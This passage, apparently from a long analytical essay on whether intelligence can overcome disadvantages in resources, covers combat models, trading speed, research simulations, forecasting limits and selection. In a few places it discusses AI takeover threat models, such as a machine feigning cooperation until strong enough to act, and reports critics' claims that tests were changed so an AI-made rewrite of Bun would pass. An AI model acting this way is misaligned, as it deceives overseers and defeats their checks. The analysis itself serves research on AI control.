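A commenter on *When do brains beat brawn in chess* argues that intelligence should matter more in the physical world than in chess, because the world has vastly more possible positions. Tic-tac-toe has so few that skill soon stops helping, and any careful person can draw against the best possible machine. The argument is plausible, but extra options help only an agent that can predict roughly where they lead. It also suggests that people dealing with a cleverer machine could limit it to a few simple options that they can check.

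### Numbers and quality in battle

Military planners have a much older model of the trade-off between numbers and quality. The engineer Frederick Lanchester devised it during the First World War, and MacKay (2005), in *Lanchester combat models*, derives it as follows. Let R and G be the numbers of red and green units still fighting, and let r and g be the number of enemies that each red or green unit destroys per unit of time. Then

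dR/dt = −gG and dG/dt = −rR.

Dividing one equation by the other and integrating shows that rR² − gG² stays constant throughout the battle. Red wins if this quantity is positive at the start, and green wins if it is negative. A side's fighting strength is therefore its effectiveness per unit times the square of its numbers. If red outnumbers green three to one, each green unit must be nine times as effective for the battle to be even.

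Numbers count twice because a larger army both fires more shots and spreads the enemy's fire over more targets. The model assumes that every unit can aim at any enemy and move to a new target at once, and that nobody retreats, surrenders or receives reinforcements. If soldiers instead fight hand to hand, or artillery fires blindly into an area, strength rises only in proportion to numbers. An army outnumbered three to one then needs units that are three times as effective to match its enemy.

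A clever commander can benefit by changing these conditions. If green can fight a force three times its size in three equal parts, one after another, it needs to be only a little more than three times as effective to win, even under the square law. Much of the value of intelligence in war may come from choosing when and where to fight, which the basic equations leave out.

The model's record against real battles is mixed. *The Least Action-Augmented Lanchester Model* (2025) cites a reanalysis of the battle of Iwo Jima in which the square law explained 99% of the variation in the data. But a law in which strength is proportional to numbers explained 90%, so the battle does not clearly rule out that law. Neither law worked well for the 1943 tank battle at Kursk. *The Wiener Path Integral Interpretation of the 3:1 Combat Rule* (2025) attributes the poor match between such models and documented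 battles to random events.

MacKay describes a more general formula in which strength depends on numbers raised to some power, and reports that researchers have found very different powers for different battles. One analysis of many battles implies a power of about 0.7, so an army outnumbered three to one would need to be only about 2.2 times as effective as its opponent, rather than nine times as the square law implies. The square law is therefore useful for thinking about why concentration matters, but not for predicting how many people it would take to defeat a smarter opponent.

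### What chess leaves out

Leela's disadvantages are small as a share of the total. A human with an extra rook has about 15% more material than Leela, whereas a newly built AI system might control almost nothing compared with the governments opposed to it. Leela's success at rook odds gives no reason to think skill could overcome a disadvantage of a thousand to one.

Chess players also see the whole board. In a real conflict a cleverer agent could hide its plans, as Pizarro did before he ambushed Atahualpa, but its opponents could hide things too. Leela cannot recruit allies during a game, whereas Cortés won largely because other people joined him. But third parties could also join forces against a machine that alarmed them.

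The rules of chess don't change during a game. Outside chess, an agent might invent a weapon that makes its opponent's resources useless, or a legislature might ban the agent from using computers.

Finally, someone who plays Leela has already agreed to a contest. Outside chess, people could refuse to put a machine in a position to compete with them, or shut it down before it became dangerous. A machine could also delay the contest by cooperating until its disadvantage had shrunk, since it might not get another chance if it acted too early and lost.

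## What does thinking faster add, and what holds it back?

An agent that thinks faster gets more thinking done before a deadline, which helps in the same way as the extra time humans had in slow games against Leela. Speed also lets an agent act before its rivals do. An agent that reacts a millionth of a second sooner than its rival has done hardly any extra thinking, but it may still get what both wanted.

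### Trading in millionths of a second

Stock traders sometimes compete almost entirely on reaction time. They post offers to buy or sell shares at stated prices, and an offer stands until someone accepts it or the trader cancels it. Suppose news from Chicago, which everyone can see, makes a share worth £10.02 while someone in London is still offering to sell it for £10.00. The first person to accept that offer gains 2p a share at the seller's expense. Traders call this sniping.

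*The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race* (Budish, Cramton and Shim, 2015) attributes the race for speed to the design of the exchanges. An exchange handles messages one at a time, in the order they arrive. Even if every firm sees the news at the same moment and owns the same equipment, one message has to come first, and its sender gets the profit. Each firm therefore wants to be slightly faster than the others, however fast they already are. The paper found that competition had raised the speed needed to win these opportunities without making them smaller or rarer. Firms have paid for microwave links between cities, undersea cables and space on the roofs of exchanges.

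Ordinary market records leave out traders who tried to accept an offer and failed. Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill (2022), in *Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading "Arms Race"*, therefore studied all the messages that passed between traders and the London Stock Exchange on 43 days in 2015, about 2.2 billion. They counted a race when at least two traders went after the same offer, at least one succeeded, at least one failed, and the messages arrived too close together for anyone to have been reacting to the winner.

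The average share in the FTSE 100, an index of Britain's largest listed companies, had 537 races a day, or about one a minute. The winner most often beat the first loser by 5 to 10 microseconds (millionths of a second). In about 4% of races, the loser's message reached the exchange first, but random delays in the exchange's computers put it behind. For each share, the races took up 0.043 seconds of the day, yet accounted for 22% of trading by value.

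Six trading firms won 82% of the races but also had 87% of the losses, so even the fastest traders often lost to one another. The average race was worth only about £2. Aquilina and colleagues estimate that the races were worth about £60 million a year in Britain, or roughly £42 for every £1 million traded. Their estimate for stock markets worldwide, $5 billion a year, is much less certain.

### Why the fastest traders did not take over the market

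Fast computers have taken over most trading since the 1990s, when people on trading floors and at desks still handled most trades. But the firms that own the fastest computers did not gain control of the companies whose shares they trade, or of the exchanges.

Trading faster has limited value. An offer left at an old price is worth only the gap between that price and the new one, multiplied by the number of shares on offer, so a firm that beats its nearest rival to it by a second earns no more than one that wins by a microsecond. Reacting quickly also doesn't help anyone judge what a company will earn in ten years.

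Rivals can buy the same equipment, so a firm has to keep spending to stay ahead. Slower traders can protect themselves by widening the gap between the prices at which they buy and sell, so investors end up paying for the sniping. Aquilina and colleagues estimate that ending the speed races would cut investors' cost of trading by 17%.

The fast firms also depend on rules that other people can change. Budish and colleagues propose that exchanges collect orders and match them in an auction every tenth of a second, which would make a lead of a few microseconds almost worthless. Regulators have not agreed whether to intervene, perhaps partly because each investor loses so little. The winning firms could lose billions of dollars a year from reform.

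Speed brought trading firms steady profits from one narrow kind of contest. It might bring much more in a contest where the prize is larger and the winner can keep others from competing again. The firms' behaviour is also weak evidence about what an agent that wanted control would do with the same profits, because the firms want money.

### Boyd's loop

Military writers often make a stronger claim for speed, which comes from John Boyd, a US Air Force colonel and former fighter pilot. From the 1970s he argued that people in a conflict repeatedly observe what is happening, orient (work out what it means), decide what to do, and act. A side that completes this loop faster can change the situation before its opponent has responded to the last change. The opponent then makes decisions for circumstances that no longer exist and becomes more and more confused.

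Boyd drew partly on air combat in the Korean War. The Soviet-built MiG-15 climbed better than the American F-86, but the F-86 gave its pilot a wider view and had powered controls that made it easier to switch between manoeuvres. American pilots claimed about ten victories for each loss. Later estimates are much lower, and many of the Americans were better trained than their opponents, so how much the faster loop contributed is unclear.

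People also often cite the fall of France in 1940 as an example of the advantage of deciding faster. German commanders near the front acted on their own initiative, while French orders were often out of date by the time they arrived. But France had also sent its best mobile troops into Belgium, away from the main German attack.

The idea is plausible, but examples like these support it only loosely. Few records show how long each side took to go round the loop, and inferring from a victory that the winner was faster would make the claim circular, in the same way as defining intelligence by success. There are also clear exceptions, such as North Vietnam, which won partly by making the war last longer than American voters would tolerate.

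Boyd strongly emphasized orientation, the step in which people interpret what they see. A commander who misunderstands the situation and acts quickly will make mistakes sooner. Moving first is most valuable when it removes the other side's options, as accepting an outdated offer does. Moving second may be better when the other side can watch and copy.

### How much faster does the whole project go?

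Most projects involve waiting as well as thinking, and faster thinking shortens only the time spent thinking. Gene Amdahl, a computer designer at IBM, pointed out a similar limit in computers in 1967. Adding processors speeds up only the part of a job that the processors can share.

Suppose a project takes time T. A share p of that time is thinking, and the rest goes on experiments, deliveries and other people's decisions. If thinking becomes s times faster, it takes pT/s, but everything else still takes (1 − p)T. Dividing the old total by the new one gives Amdahl's law:

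speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s).

Suppose a project takes 100 days, 90 of them spent thinking. If thinking becomes 1,000 times faster, those 90 days shrink to about two hours. The other 10 days remain, so the project takes 10.09 days, which is about 9.9 times faster. Even infinitely fast thinking would make it only 10 times faster. If thinking took up only half of the project, the limit would be twice as fast.

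The same limit applies to Boyd's loop. A commander who needs three hours to decide and nine hours to move the troops can cut the loop from twelve hours to nine by deciding instantly, but shortening it further requires moving the troops faster.

Amdahl's law may underestimate the advantage because it assumes that the faster thinker carries out the same project in the same way. If more careful planning made half the experiments unnecessary, the 100-day project would take about five days, a speedup of nearly 20 times. The agent could also keep to the original deadline and do the equivalent of about 246 years of thinking in the 90 days not spent waiting. How much that would help depends on whether more thought would lead to a better solution.

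### A simulation of research

Hendrik Luuk, a researcher at the drug company Pfizer, asks how much intelligence could speed up discovery if every idea still needed a test. Luuk (2026), in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, simulates this as follows:

1. An agent has a list of hypotheses. A few would improve its position if it confirmed them, and most are useless. It can test some of them only after it has confirmed others.
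2. With probability b, the agent picks the hypothesis that would help most. Otherwise it picks one at random. The number b stands for its intelligence.
3. It tests the hypothesis, which takes a fixed time whatever the value of b.
4. If the hypothesis helps, the agent keeps the improvement, and new hypotheses may become available. If not, the test was wasted.
5. The agent continues until it has tested every available hypothesis that could help. Luuk measures how long it took to make its last improvement.

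If a share r of the list is useful, the chance that any one test succeeds is b + (1 − b)r. An agent with intelligence b₁ therefore makes its next discovery sooner than an agent with intelligence b₂ by a factor of

[b₁ + (1 − b₁)r] / [b₂ + (1 − b₂)r].

For example, let b₁ = 0.9, b₂ = 0.1 and r = 0.1. The cleverer agent succeeds in 91% of its tests and the other in 19%, so the cleverer one is about 4.8 times as fast. If every hypothesis on the list is useful, both agents always succeed and intelligence makes no difference. As useful hypotheses become rarer, the ratio rises towards a limit of 0.9/0.1, or 9.

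Luuk ran the simulation 100 times for each of several settings. A test took 1 unit of time in digital settings and 100 units in physical ones. In some settings, ten important hypotheses also needed approval, so that each took 20 times as long as usual to test in the digital case and 5 times as long in the physical one. The average times were:

| Setting | Ordinary agent (b = 0.1) | Cleverer agent (b = 0.9) | Speed-up |
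|---|---|---|---|
| Most knowledge already available, no useless hypotheses added | 22 | 12 | 1.8 |
| Digital | 90 | 10.5 | 8.6 |
| Digital, with approvals | 146 | 51.5 | 2.8 |
| Physical | 8,753 | 979 | 8.9 |
| Physical, with approvals | 10,093 | 1,846 | 5.5 |

Intelligence gave almost the same relative advantage in the digital and physical settings, but the more intelligent agent needed about 93 times as long in the physical one. This agent finishes its digital project in about ten minutes if a digital test takes a minute, but it needs about ten weeks for its physical project if a physical test takes a week, which gives other people time to notice and respond.

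Luuk concludes that approvals slow down very intelligent agents disproportionately. That is true of the ratios, but in the digital setting approvals added less time for the cleverer agent (about 41 units) than for the ordinary one (about 56). The cleverer agent's time grew by a larger proportion only because it had been so fast before, as Amdahl's law would predict. It still finished in about a third of the ordinary agent's time.

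### Assumptions that limit the clever agent

The ceiling of 9 comes from how Luuk set up the scale. He treats intelligence as a probability, so it cannot exceed 1, and he chose 0.1 for an ordinary agent without measuring it in human scientists. With a weaker agent at 0.009, the cleverer one was 54.5 times faster in the digital setting, and the ceiling was 100.

Raising b from 0.9 to 1 made the agent at most 12% faster. This doesn't show that real minds have little room to improve, because an agent at 1 already makes the best immediate choice every time. That is too generous, as Luuk notes, since no real agent could know which untested hypothesis is best. But the simulation also limits clever agents, because every agent chooses from the same list and can't come up with a better hypothesis that isn't on it.

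Luuk calls the fixed test time his model's "strongest structural commitment". Suppose a project needs 100 week-long tests, one after another. If an agent first spent ten weeks building an instrument that cut each test to a day, it would finish in about 24 weeks instead of 100. Luuk replies that the agent would have to test the instrument too. But it would only have to do that once, and it would save time on every later test. He accepts that the simulation leaves this out.

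Thinking can also replace some tests. AlphaFold, an AI system from Google DeepMind, predicts the shapes of many proteins in minutes, whereas measuring one in a laboratory can take months or years. But AlphaFold learned from a large collection of shapes that scientists had already measured, so it depended on decades of slow physical work.

The agents also run only one test at a time. In the physical setting, even the agent with b = 1 took 902 units, about as long as nine tests in a row. If those tests did not depend on one another and the agent had nine laboratories, it could finish in 100 units.

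Luuk replies that many discoveries depend on earlier ones, and that some tests are slow however many run at once. Ten five-year drug trials run at the same time still take five years. An agent would also need money and permission to use so many laboratories.

When tests are cheap and independent, parallel testing may benefit someone with many laboratories more than the best thinker. With enough laboratories, they could test every option at once and wouldn't need to choose well.

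### Translating Bun in eleven days

A recent software project shows what can happen when tests are fast and many can run at once. Bun, a widely used program for running JavaScript, consisted of about 535,000 lines of code in a language called Zig. Errors in how it managed memory kept causing crashes and leaks. Its creator, Jarred Sumner, wanted to translate it into Rust, a language whose compiler catches many such errors before the program runs.

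In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Sumner (2026) estimates that the rewrite would have taken a small team a full year, during which it could not have fixed bugs or added features. Using a pre-release version of the AI model Claude Fable 5, he did it in 11 days in May 2026. Taken at face value, that is about 33 times faster. Sumner is not neutral, since Anthropic, which makes Claude, bought Bun in December 2025 and employs him.

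He first spent about three hours working out rules for the translation with Claude, then tried them on three files. He then ran up to 64 copies of Claude at once. After one copy translated some code, two others checked it without seeing the first one's reasoning. He told the checkers to assume the code was wrong and look for mistakes. At its peak, the system produced about 1,300 lines a minute.

Within about two minutes of the first full run, copies of Claude were undoing one another's work. Giving each copy its own version of the project would have filled the disk, so Sumner divided the copies among four versions and banned the commands that had caused the problem.

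According to the hourly figures in Sumner's account, the copies added about 796,000 lines on the first day, and none of the code worked at first. Most of the other ten days went to fixing errors, getting the tests to pass and cleaning up. Writing the first day's code instantly would have shortened the project by only about 10%. Some of the later work was also thinking, so making Claude faster throughout would have saved more time.

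The job suited this method unusually well. Claude had a working program to copy, so it didn't have to decide what the new one should do. Bun already had tests that made about a million checks. They were written in a third language, TypeScript, so they could check the Rust version without being translated first. Few projects outside software begin with anything like this.

Work remained after the Rust version passed the tests. Techzine's *Bun zet verrassende stap van Zig naar Rust*, a Dutch trade report, mentions reports of bugs that the Zig version did not have, and critics who said that some tests had been changed so that the Rust version would pass. In *How is the Bun Rewrite in Rust Going?*, the developer Tom Lockwood (2026) used the project's public records to show that by 27 July there had been no official release for 11 weeks. The number of changes proposed by Bun's automated account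 and still awaiting a decision had almost doubled in 18 days, from 1,277 to 2,475.

Sumner estimated that the work would take a human team a year. If that year would have ended with a finished release, it should be compared with the roughly 12 weeks that had passed since the translation began, which makes the project at most about four times faster than the human estimate, not 33. This may understate the speedup, because the Rust version was already in use. Willison (2026) found it inside Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, apparently running on millions of devices.

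Breaking into a computer network may not require such a long final stage. A new version of Bun has to work for all its users, but an attacker may need only one flaw and can often test an idea in seconds. AI research also happens largely on computers, though training a large model can take months. Luuk accepts that his argument about slow experiments is weakest in digital settings. To make even a very fast program wait, he recommends requiring a physical key or several people's approval for the most important actions.

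## Where do the returns to better planning run out?

Slow experiments delay even a very fast thinker. Unpredictability may be a harder limit, because if nobody can tell what a plan will lead to in five years, extra thought about the fifth year is wasted. The computer scientists Barak and Edelman made this argument in 2022 in *AI will change the world, but won’t take it over*. They accept that AI will surpass people in many technical and creative fields, and that someone may build an AI system with long-term goals. But they doubt that such a system would be much better at strategy than people with their own AI tools.

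### The AI chief executive

Barak and Edelman imagine two competing firms. One has a human chief executive with AI engineers and advisers, and the other is staffed entirely by AI. In the first firm, an AI adviser might suggest selling a product at a loss to gain market share. The chief executive can follow the reasoning, decide, and later check whether market share rose.

An AI chief executive would add much more only if it found strategies too complex to explain briefly. Barak and Edelman compare these to a queen sacrifice in chess that works because there is a good answer to every possible reply, and to every reply after that. The firm's board would have to follow such a strategy blindly for years. Barak and Edelman see little or no evidence that such strategies work outside games, and they think the real world is too unpredictable for plans with so many branches.

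They call a goal short-term if people can judge the result on its own merits, as with a bridge design or a piece of software. Long-term goals, such as raising a country's income over a generation or taking over the world, need a strategy that nobody can assess with confidence until someone has carried it out.

One reader objected that an AI system needs to find only one strategy with a big advantage, so Barak and Edelman would have to rule out every such strategy. That would be a fair criticism of a proof, but they claim only that their view is more likely true than false. Another reader pointed out that scientists also plan far ahead. The mathematician Richard Hamilton outlined a way to prove the Poincaré conjecture, a famous problem about three-dimensional shapes, long before Grigori Perelman completed the proof.

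### What has changed since 2022

When Barak and Edelman wrote, GPT-3 was a leading language model, and reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding good results, had worked mainly in games. They thought it would struggle with long tasks. Suppose a system gets a reward only after H steps, and each step has a probability p of leading to a dead end. It then reaches the reward with probability

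(1 − p)^H.

If the system has a 5% chance of failing at each step, it completes a 100-step task in only about 0.6% of its attempts, so it rarely gets any reward to learn from.

This obstacle turned out to be less serious than it looked. Developers now routinely use reinforcement learning to train language models in mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answers. By the same formula, if the chance of a mistake at each step falls to 0.5%, the success rate on the 100-step task rises to about 61%. Cutting the error rate to a tenth lets a model complete tasks about ten times as long with the same success rate.

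Copies of Claude worked for 11 days on Sumner's translation of Bun, which would have been far beyond any AI system of 2022. But it was still a short-term task in Barak and Edelman's sense, because Bun's tests showed whether the new code worked. Nobody has a similar test for a company's ten-year strategy. Progress since 2022 therefore weakens their argument about training more than their argument about unpredictability.

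### How far ahead does better information let anyone see?

Weather is Barak and Edelman's main example of a system that becomes unpredictable. Suppose a forecast starts with a small error e, which doubles every d days. After t days the error is e · 2^(t/d). If the forecast becomes useless when the error reaches L, it is useful for

T = d · log₂(L/e) days.

If forecast errors double every d days, measuring the starting conditions k times more accurately extends the forecast by d · log₂(k) days. With a doubling time of two days, a tenfold improvement adds about 6.6 days. Each further 6.6 days requires another tenfold improvement, so a thousandfold improvement adds about 20 days.

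A few extra days of foresight can still help a lot. *What is the Predictability Limit of Midlatitude Weather?* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2018) reports that the US National Hurricane Center's five-day forecasts of Atlantic storm tracks were more accurate in 2016 than its two-day forecasts were in 1990, which gives people much more time to leave. In a contest, an agent may also only need to see slightly further ahead than its rivals.

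### The limit of weather forecasting

Useful forecasts of everyday weather outside the tropics now reach about 10 days ahead, up from 7 days thirty years earlier. To find out how much further they could go, Zhang and colleagues ran the European weather centre's model ten times from slightly different starting conditions, and repeated this for six dates. The starting conditions differed by as much as the errors in current measurements in one set of runs, and by a tenth as much in the other.

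The runs drifted apart until they were no more alike than randomly chosen weather for that time of year. This took 10 to 12 days with today's errors and 14 to 15 days with the smaller ones. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the limit is about two weeks, and that a tenfold improvement would add at most about five days. They also estimate that halving today's errors would add about two days, which matches the formula if errors double every two days. With that doubling time, however, the formula gives 6.6 days for a tenfold improvement, more than their maximum of about five.

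The formula is too optimistic because very small errors grow faster than larger ones. A tiny error first changes where individual showers and thunderstorms form, and those changes then spread to larger weather systems. Zhang and colleagues describe this with the equation

dε/dt = (αε + β)(1 − ε),

where ε is the error as a share of its maximum. The rate α describes how existing errors grow, and β describes the new error that small-scale weather adds even when the starting conditions are nearly perfect. The last factor slows growth as the error approaches its maximum. If β were zero, each tenfold improvement would add about the same number of days. With β above zero, even a forecast that starts with no error eventually fails.

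For example, suppose that small errors would double every day without β (α = 0.69), that β is 0.001 per day, and that a forecast is useful until its error reaches half the maximum. These numbers are only illustrative, but they show how the gains shrink:

| Starting error, as a share of the maximum | Useful forecast |
|---|---|
| 1% | 6.4 days |
| 0.1% | 8.7 days |
| 0.01% | 9.3 days |
| None | 9.4 days |

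The first tenfold improvement adds more than two days, but going from the third row to perfect information adds only about two hours. Zhang and colleagues expect a similar pattern in the real atmosphere, where improvements far beyond the first tenfold one might add only hours or minutes.

*Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning* (Vonich and Hakim, 2025) seems to contradict this. Vonich and Hakim used GraphCast, an AI weather model from Google DeepMind, to forecast weather that had already happened in 2020. After each run, they compared the forecast with the actual weather, adjusted the starting conditions to reduce the error, and ran the model again. Across 732 starting times, this reduced the error at ten days by an average of 86%. In a smaller set of longer runs, the forecasts stayed useful for about 27 days.

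Nobody could have made these forecasts at the time, because choosing the starting conditions required knowing the outcome. Zhang and colleagues asked how long a forecast stays accurate if its starting conditions are slightly wrong, whereas Vonich and Hakim asked whether any starting conditions would have given a good forecast. The limit can be much longer in the second case. When Vonich and Hakim ran GraphCast from nearly identical starting conditions, the differences still doubled about once a day. At that rate, extending a forecast from 10 days to 30 through better measurement alone would require starting errors about a million times smaller.

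Some of the adjustments also corrected faults in GraphCast instead of mistakes about the weather. They reduced GraphCast's error at four days by 62%, but that of another model, Pangu-Weather, by only 21%. A follow-up, *Distinguishing Initial-Condition and Model Error Using Machine-Learning Weather Models* (Vonich and Hakim, 2026), reports similar improvements from adjusting GraphCast itself and leaving the starting conditions unchanged. So it is unclear how much of the extra forecast range reflects the predictability of the atmosphere.

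Vonich and Hakim suggest that small-scale errors may affect large weather systems only weakly. If so, the two-week limit is too pessimistic, and better information about large-scale conditions could improve forecasts more than Zhang and colleagues expect. But GraphCast's coarse grid leaves out individual thunderstorms, where Zhang and colleagues think the fastest errors begin.

### Predicting people's lives

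There is no agreed equation for how errors grow in predictions about human affairs, so the evidence comes from testing such predictions. In the Fragile Families Challenge, 160 research teams used data about American children from birth to age nine to predict six outcomes at age fifteen, including the child's school grades, whether the family had been evicted, and whether the main caregiver had lost a job. The organisers held back some of the outcomes and scored the predictions against them.

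The score was R², which is 0 for guessing the average for every family and 1 for getting everything right. The best models scored only about 0.2 for school grades and material hardship, and about 0.05 for the other four outcomes. *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration* (Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues, 2020) reports that the best models did only slightly better than a simple benchmark that used four facts about each family, although the teams had thousands to choose from.

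Scores are hard to compare across outcomes because some events are much rarer than others. *The InterModel Vigorish (IMV) as a flexible and portable approach* gives the rates as 6% for eviction, 21% for layoffs and 23% for job training. A prediction that no family will face eviction is right 94% of the time but doesn't identify which families are at risk.

Salganik and colleagues also found that the size of the errors depended strongly on the family and only weakly on the prediction method. Every team had the same information, so the small effect of cleverer methods is good evidence about the returns to intelligence as distinct from capability.

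However, the data covered only a few thousand families and may have left out what mattered most. To find out why such predictions fail, Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues interviewed 40 families from the same long-running study for *The origins of unpredictability in life outcome prediction tasks* (2024). An agent free to act in the world could also interview people, or wait and ask again later. The challenge shows that more thought adds little when the data are fixed, but a clever agent may be better at working out what data to collect.

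### Are leaders the cleverest people?

Barak and Edelman also argue that if processing information were the key to leadership, leaders would come from the top 0.1% of people on tests of it. They use Swedish data from Dal Bó, Finan and colleagues (2017), in *Who Becomes a Politician?*. Sweden's army tested nearly all young men for general intelligence, and psychologists interviewed those with average or better results to judge their potential as leaders. Both scores run from 1 to 9. Dal Bó and colleagues matched the scores of men born between 1951 and 1980 to their later jobs:

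| Group | Cognitive score | Leadership score |
|---|---|---|
| All men tested | 5.1 | 5.3 |
| Mayors | 6.2 | 6.4 |
| Members of parliament | 6.4 | 6.6 |
| Chief executives, 10–24 employees | 5.8 | 6.1 |
| Chief executives, 25–249 employees | 6.2 | 6.4 |
| Chief executives, 250 or more employees | 6.7 | 6.8 |
| Lawyers and judges | 6.8 | 6.5 |
| Academic economists | 7.0 | 5.9 |
| Doctors | 7.4 | 6.5 |

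Doctors have the highest cognitive scores, but the chief executives of large companies earn about three times as much. The executives' scores are clearly above average, though far from the top 0.1%. Science Norway's *The people who become CEOs aren’t necessarily the smartest in the company* reports that a large company probably has more than a hundred employees who are smarter than its chief executive.

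The same table also contains evidence against Barak and Edelman. Chief executives of larger companies have higher cognitive scores than those of smaller ones, and members of parliament score higher than mayors. Family background doesn't explain most of this, since elected politicians also score well above their brothers. Intelligence seems to help people reach positions with more responsibility, though other things help too.

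The scores also show who gets a job, not who does it well. Medical schools select students largely by grades, while voters and company boards look for other qualities too. Barak and Edelman reply that companies pay chief executives so much that they would surely hire cleverer ones if this raised profits. But a company needs someone who is clever, good with people, experienced and willing to take the job, and few people are exceptional in every respect. An AI developer might not face this shortage, because it could copy a system with the right combination.

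The biggest weakness of the Swedish data is how little the groups differ. The gap between doctors and mayors is 1.2 points, or about two-thirds of a standard deviation. Even if such a gap made no difference to political success, a far larger one might. Similarly, if zoologists found that the leader of a group of chimpanzees was seldom its best problem-solver, they would have learned nothing about how chimpanzees would fare against people.

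Barak and Edelman argue that larger differences might not matter either. Any computer above a certain threshold can calculate anything that any other computer can, given enough time and memory. They suggest that humans have crossed a similar threshold, so the resources of society as a whole now limit us more than any individual's brain does. But enough time can mean thousands of years, which is how long a person with a pencil would need to do one second of a laptop's work. We can't tell from the Swedish scores whether much greater intelligence would make a better strategist.

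### AI systems in forecasting tournaments

Forecasting tournaments are a more direct test, because people and machines answer the same questions before anyone knows the outcomes. In the summer 2025 Metaculus Cup, which had several hundred entrants, an AI system from the British start-up Mantic finished eighth. On ForecastBench, an ongoing test run by the Forecasting Research Institute, the best human forecasters still outperformed every language model that autumn. AI models have improved much since then, so these results may understate what they can do in 2026.

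Most tournament questions resolve within weeks or months, so a good score is weak evidence of skill at planning over decades. But tournaments could help show where better forecasting stops being possible. The psychologist Philip Tetlock, who studied unusually accurate forecasters, advises people to work on questions in the "Goldilocks zone", where effort improves forecasts most, and to skip those that a rule of thumb can answer or on which nobody beats chance. If machines level off near the scores of the best humans, the events probably can't be predicted much better, as Barak and Edelman would expect. If machines keep improving well past that level, the limits of human forecasters explain some of what looks like chaos.

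### Acting well without seeing far ahead

An agent may not need long forecasts to reach a distant goal. Someone balancing a broom on one hand can't predict where it will lean in a minute, but can keep it upright by watching it and moving the hand. Suppose an error of one unit doubles every two days. After 20 days without correction, it grows to 1,024 units. An agent that measures and corrects the error every two days keeps it to about two units at most.

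An agent can correct its course as problems appear, which is a strong reply to the claim that chaos defeats long-term plans. This favors whoever notices problems and responds fastest. But correction works only if the agent can see the problem in time and has enough power to fix it, and it fails when a single mistake is final. For example, an AI system that people would shut down after one failed attempt to gain control could not succeed by trial and error.

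Planners can also choose plans that still work after surprises. Cortés could not have predicted smallpox or his expulsion from Tenochtitlan, but his alliance with Tlaxcala gave him somewhere to recover. Money, allies and spare time are useful in most futures, so an agent can build them up without knowing which future will come. But people of ordinary ability can do this too, for example by keeping savings, so a cleverer planner would gain more by spotting weaknesses that others had missed.

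Finally, an agent can make its surroundings more predictable. A farmer who irrigates has less need to forecast rain, and a company with a ten-year supply contract doesn't have to guess next year's prices. Governments do this on a larger scale when they build flood defences or enforce contracts. But this usually takes land, money or authority, so it helps a powerful agent keep its position more than it helps a weak one rise.

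## Do small advantages grow into lasting dominance?

Unpredictability may keep a clever planner's advantage small, but a small advantage can become a large one if it compounds. The tendency claim, that intelligence outweighs differences in starting position over long periods, depends on this compounding.

### How growth changes shares

Suppose two parties grow at constant rates g₁ and g₂. After a time t, the ratio of the first party's size to the second's has changed by a factor of

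exp((g₁ − g₂)t).

If a party starts with 1% of the total and grows 5 percentage points a year faster than everyone else combined, it reaches half of the total in about 92 years. If it grows 50 points faster, it takes about 9 years. In both cases, going from half to 99% takes the same time again.

Starting size matters less than one might expect. A party that starts with 0.1% of the total instead of 1%, with the same 5-point lead in annual growth, reaches half only about 46 years later. But the lead has to last the whole time, and rivals often end it by copying the leader, as Japan did in the nineteenth century.

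MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) estimate in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* that human research effort grows by less than 5% a year, and that the total cognitive work of AI systems grows more than 500 times as fast. Once AI does about as much of this work as people do, they expect a century's worth of technological progress in under a decade. They compare all AI systems with all people, so their estimates don't show whether one system or developer would pull ahead of the others.

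### Why most newcomers die out

The growth formula leaves out luck, which can eliminate a small party before its advantage has had time to work. The statistician Patrick Moran described a simple model of this in 1958. A population always has N members. At each step, one member has an offspring identical to itself and one member dies. Fitter members are more likely to reproduce, but everyone is equally likely to die. If a single newcomer has fitness r and everyone else has fitness 1, the newcomer's descendants eventually make up the whole population with probability

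(1 − 1/r) / (1 − 1/r^N).

A newcomer with 10% higher fitness (r = 1.1) takes over a large population only about 9% of the time, and its line dies out the other 91%. A newcomer with no advantage would take over with probability 1/N, or 0.1% in a population of 1,000, so the advantage makes a takeover about 90 times more likely in a population of that size.

Larger groups of newcomers are much more likely to succeed. Ten newcomers with the same 10% advantage succeed about 61% of the time, and fifty succeed more than 99% of the time. An advantage can also take hold through repeated attempts. If 24 such newcomers appear, each after the previous one's line has died out, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 90%. Evolution can therefore favour a trait reliably even though most of the individuals who first have it leave no lasting descendants.

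Luck matters more when there are few competitors. In a population of ten, a newcomer with 10% higher fitness has about a 15% chance of taking over, compared with 10% for one with no advantage. Only a handful of companies build the most capable AI systems, so if competition among them works at all like this, a slightly better company could easily lose.

A developer can run thousands of copies of a program at once, which would probably protect it from dying out early if the copies disappeared one at a time, as Moran's model assumes. But copies that share a fault or an owner could all disappear together.

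### Do markets reward accurate beliefs?

Economists have long argued that markets, too, select the fittest. In the 1950s Armen Alchian and Milton Friedman suggested that competition eliminates unprofitable firms regardless of how their managers make decisions. Others extended the argument to investors with the market selection hypothesis, the idea that markets move wealth over time to the people with the most accurate beliefs. *Market Competition and Selection* (Blume and Easley, 2007) reviews the attempts to prove it.

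For example, suppose two investors, A and B, bet against each other repeatedly on an event that has a 60% chance of happening each time. A believes the chance is 60%, and B believes it is 50%. Each divides their money between the two outcomes in proportion to their beliefs. When the event happens, A's wealth relative to B's grows by a factor of 0.6/0.5, or 1.2. When it doesn't, the ratio shrinks by a factor of 0.4/0.5, or 0.8. On a logarithmic scale, its average growth per period is

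0.6 · ln(1.2) + 0.4 · ln(0.8) ≈ 0.020,

or about 2%. If they start with equal wealth, A typically has about 7.5 times as much as B after 100 periods. B is still ahead about 18% of the time at that point, but in the long run A ends up with almost everything.

Now suppose that B is also more patient. Economists measure patience with a discount factor, which says how much a person values spending in the next period compared with spending now. In this example, it equals the share of their wealth that each investor saves. If A's discount factor is 0.95 and B's is 0.98, A spends 5% of their wealth each period and B spends 2%. The growth of A's relative wealth becomes

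0.020 + ln(0.95/0.98) ≈ −0.011.

B now gains about 1.1% a period and eventually takes over, even though it never learns the right odds. A would need a discount factor of at least about 0.96 to survive.

Alvaro Sandroni proved in 2000 that the hypothesis holds if investors are equally patient and markets are complete, which means that people can trade on every possible event. If some investors have accurate beliefs, only investors with accurate beliefs survive. Willingness to take risks makes no difference. But the result can fail when:

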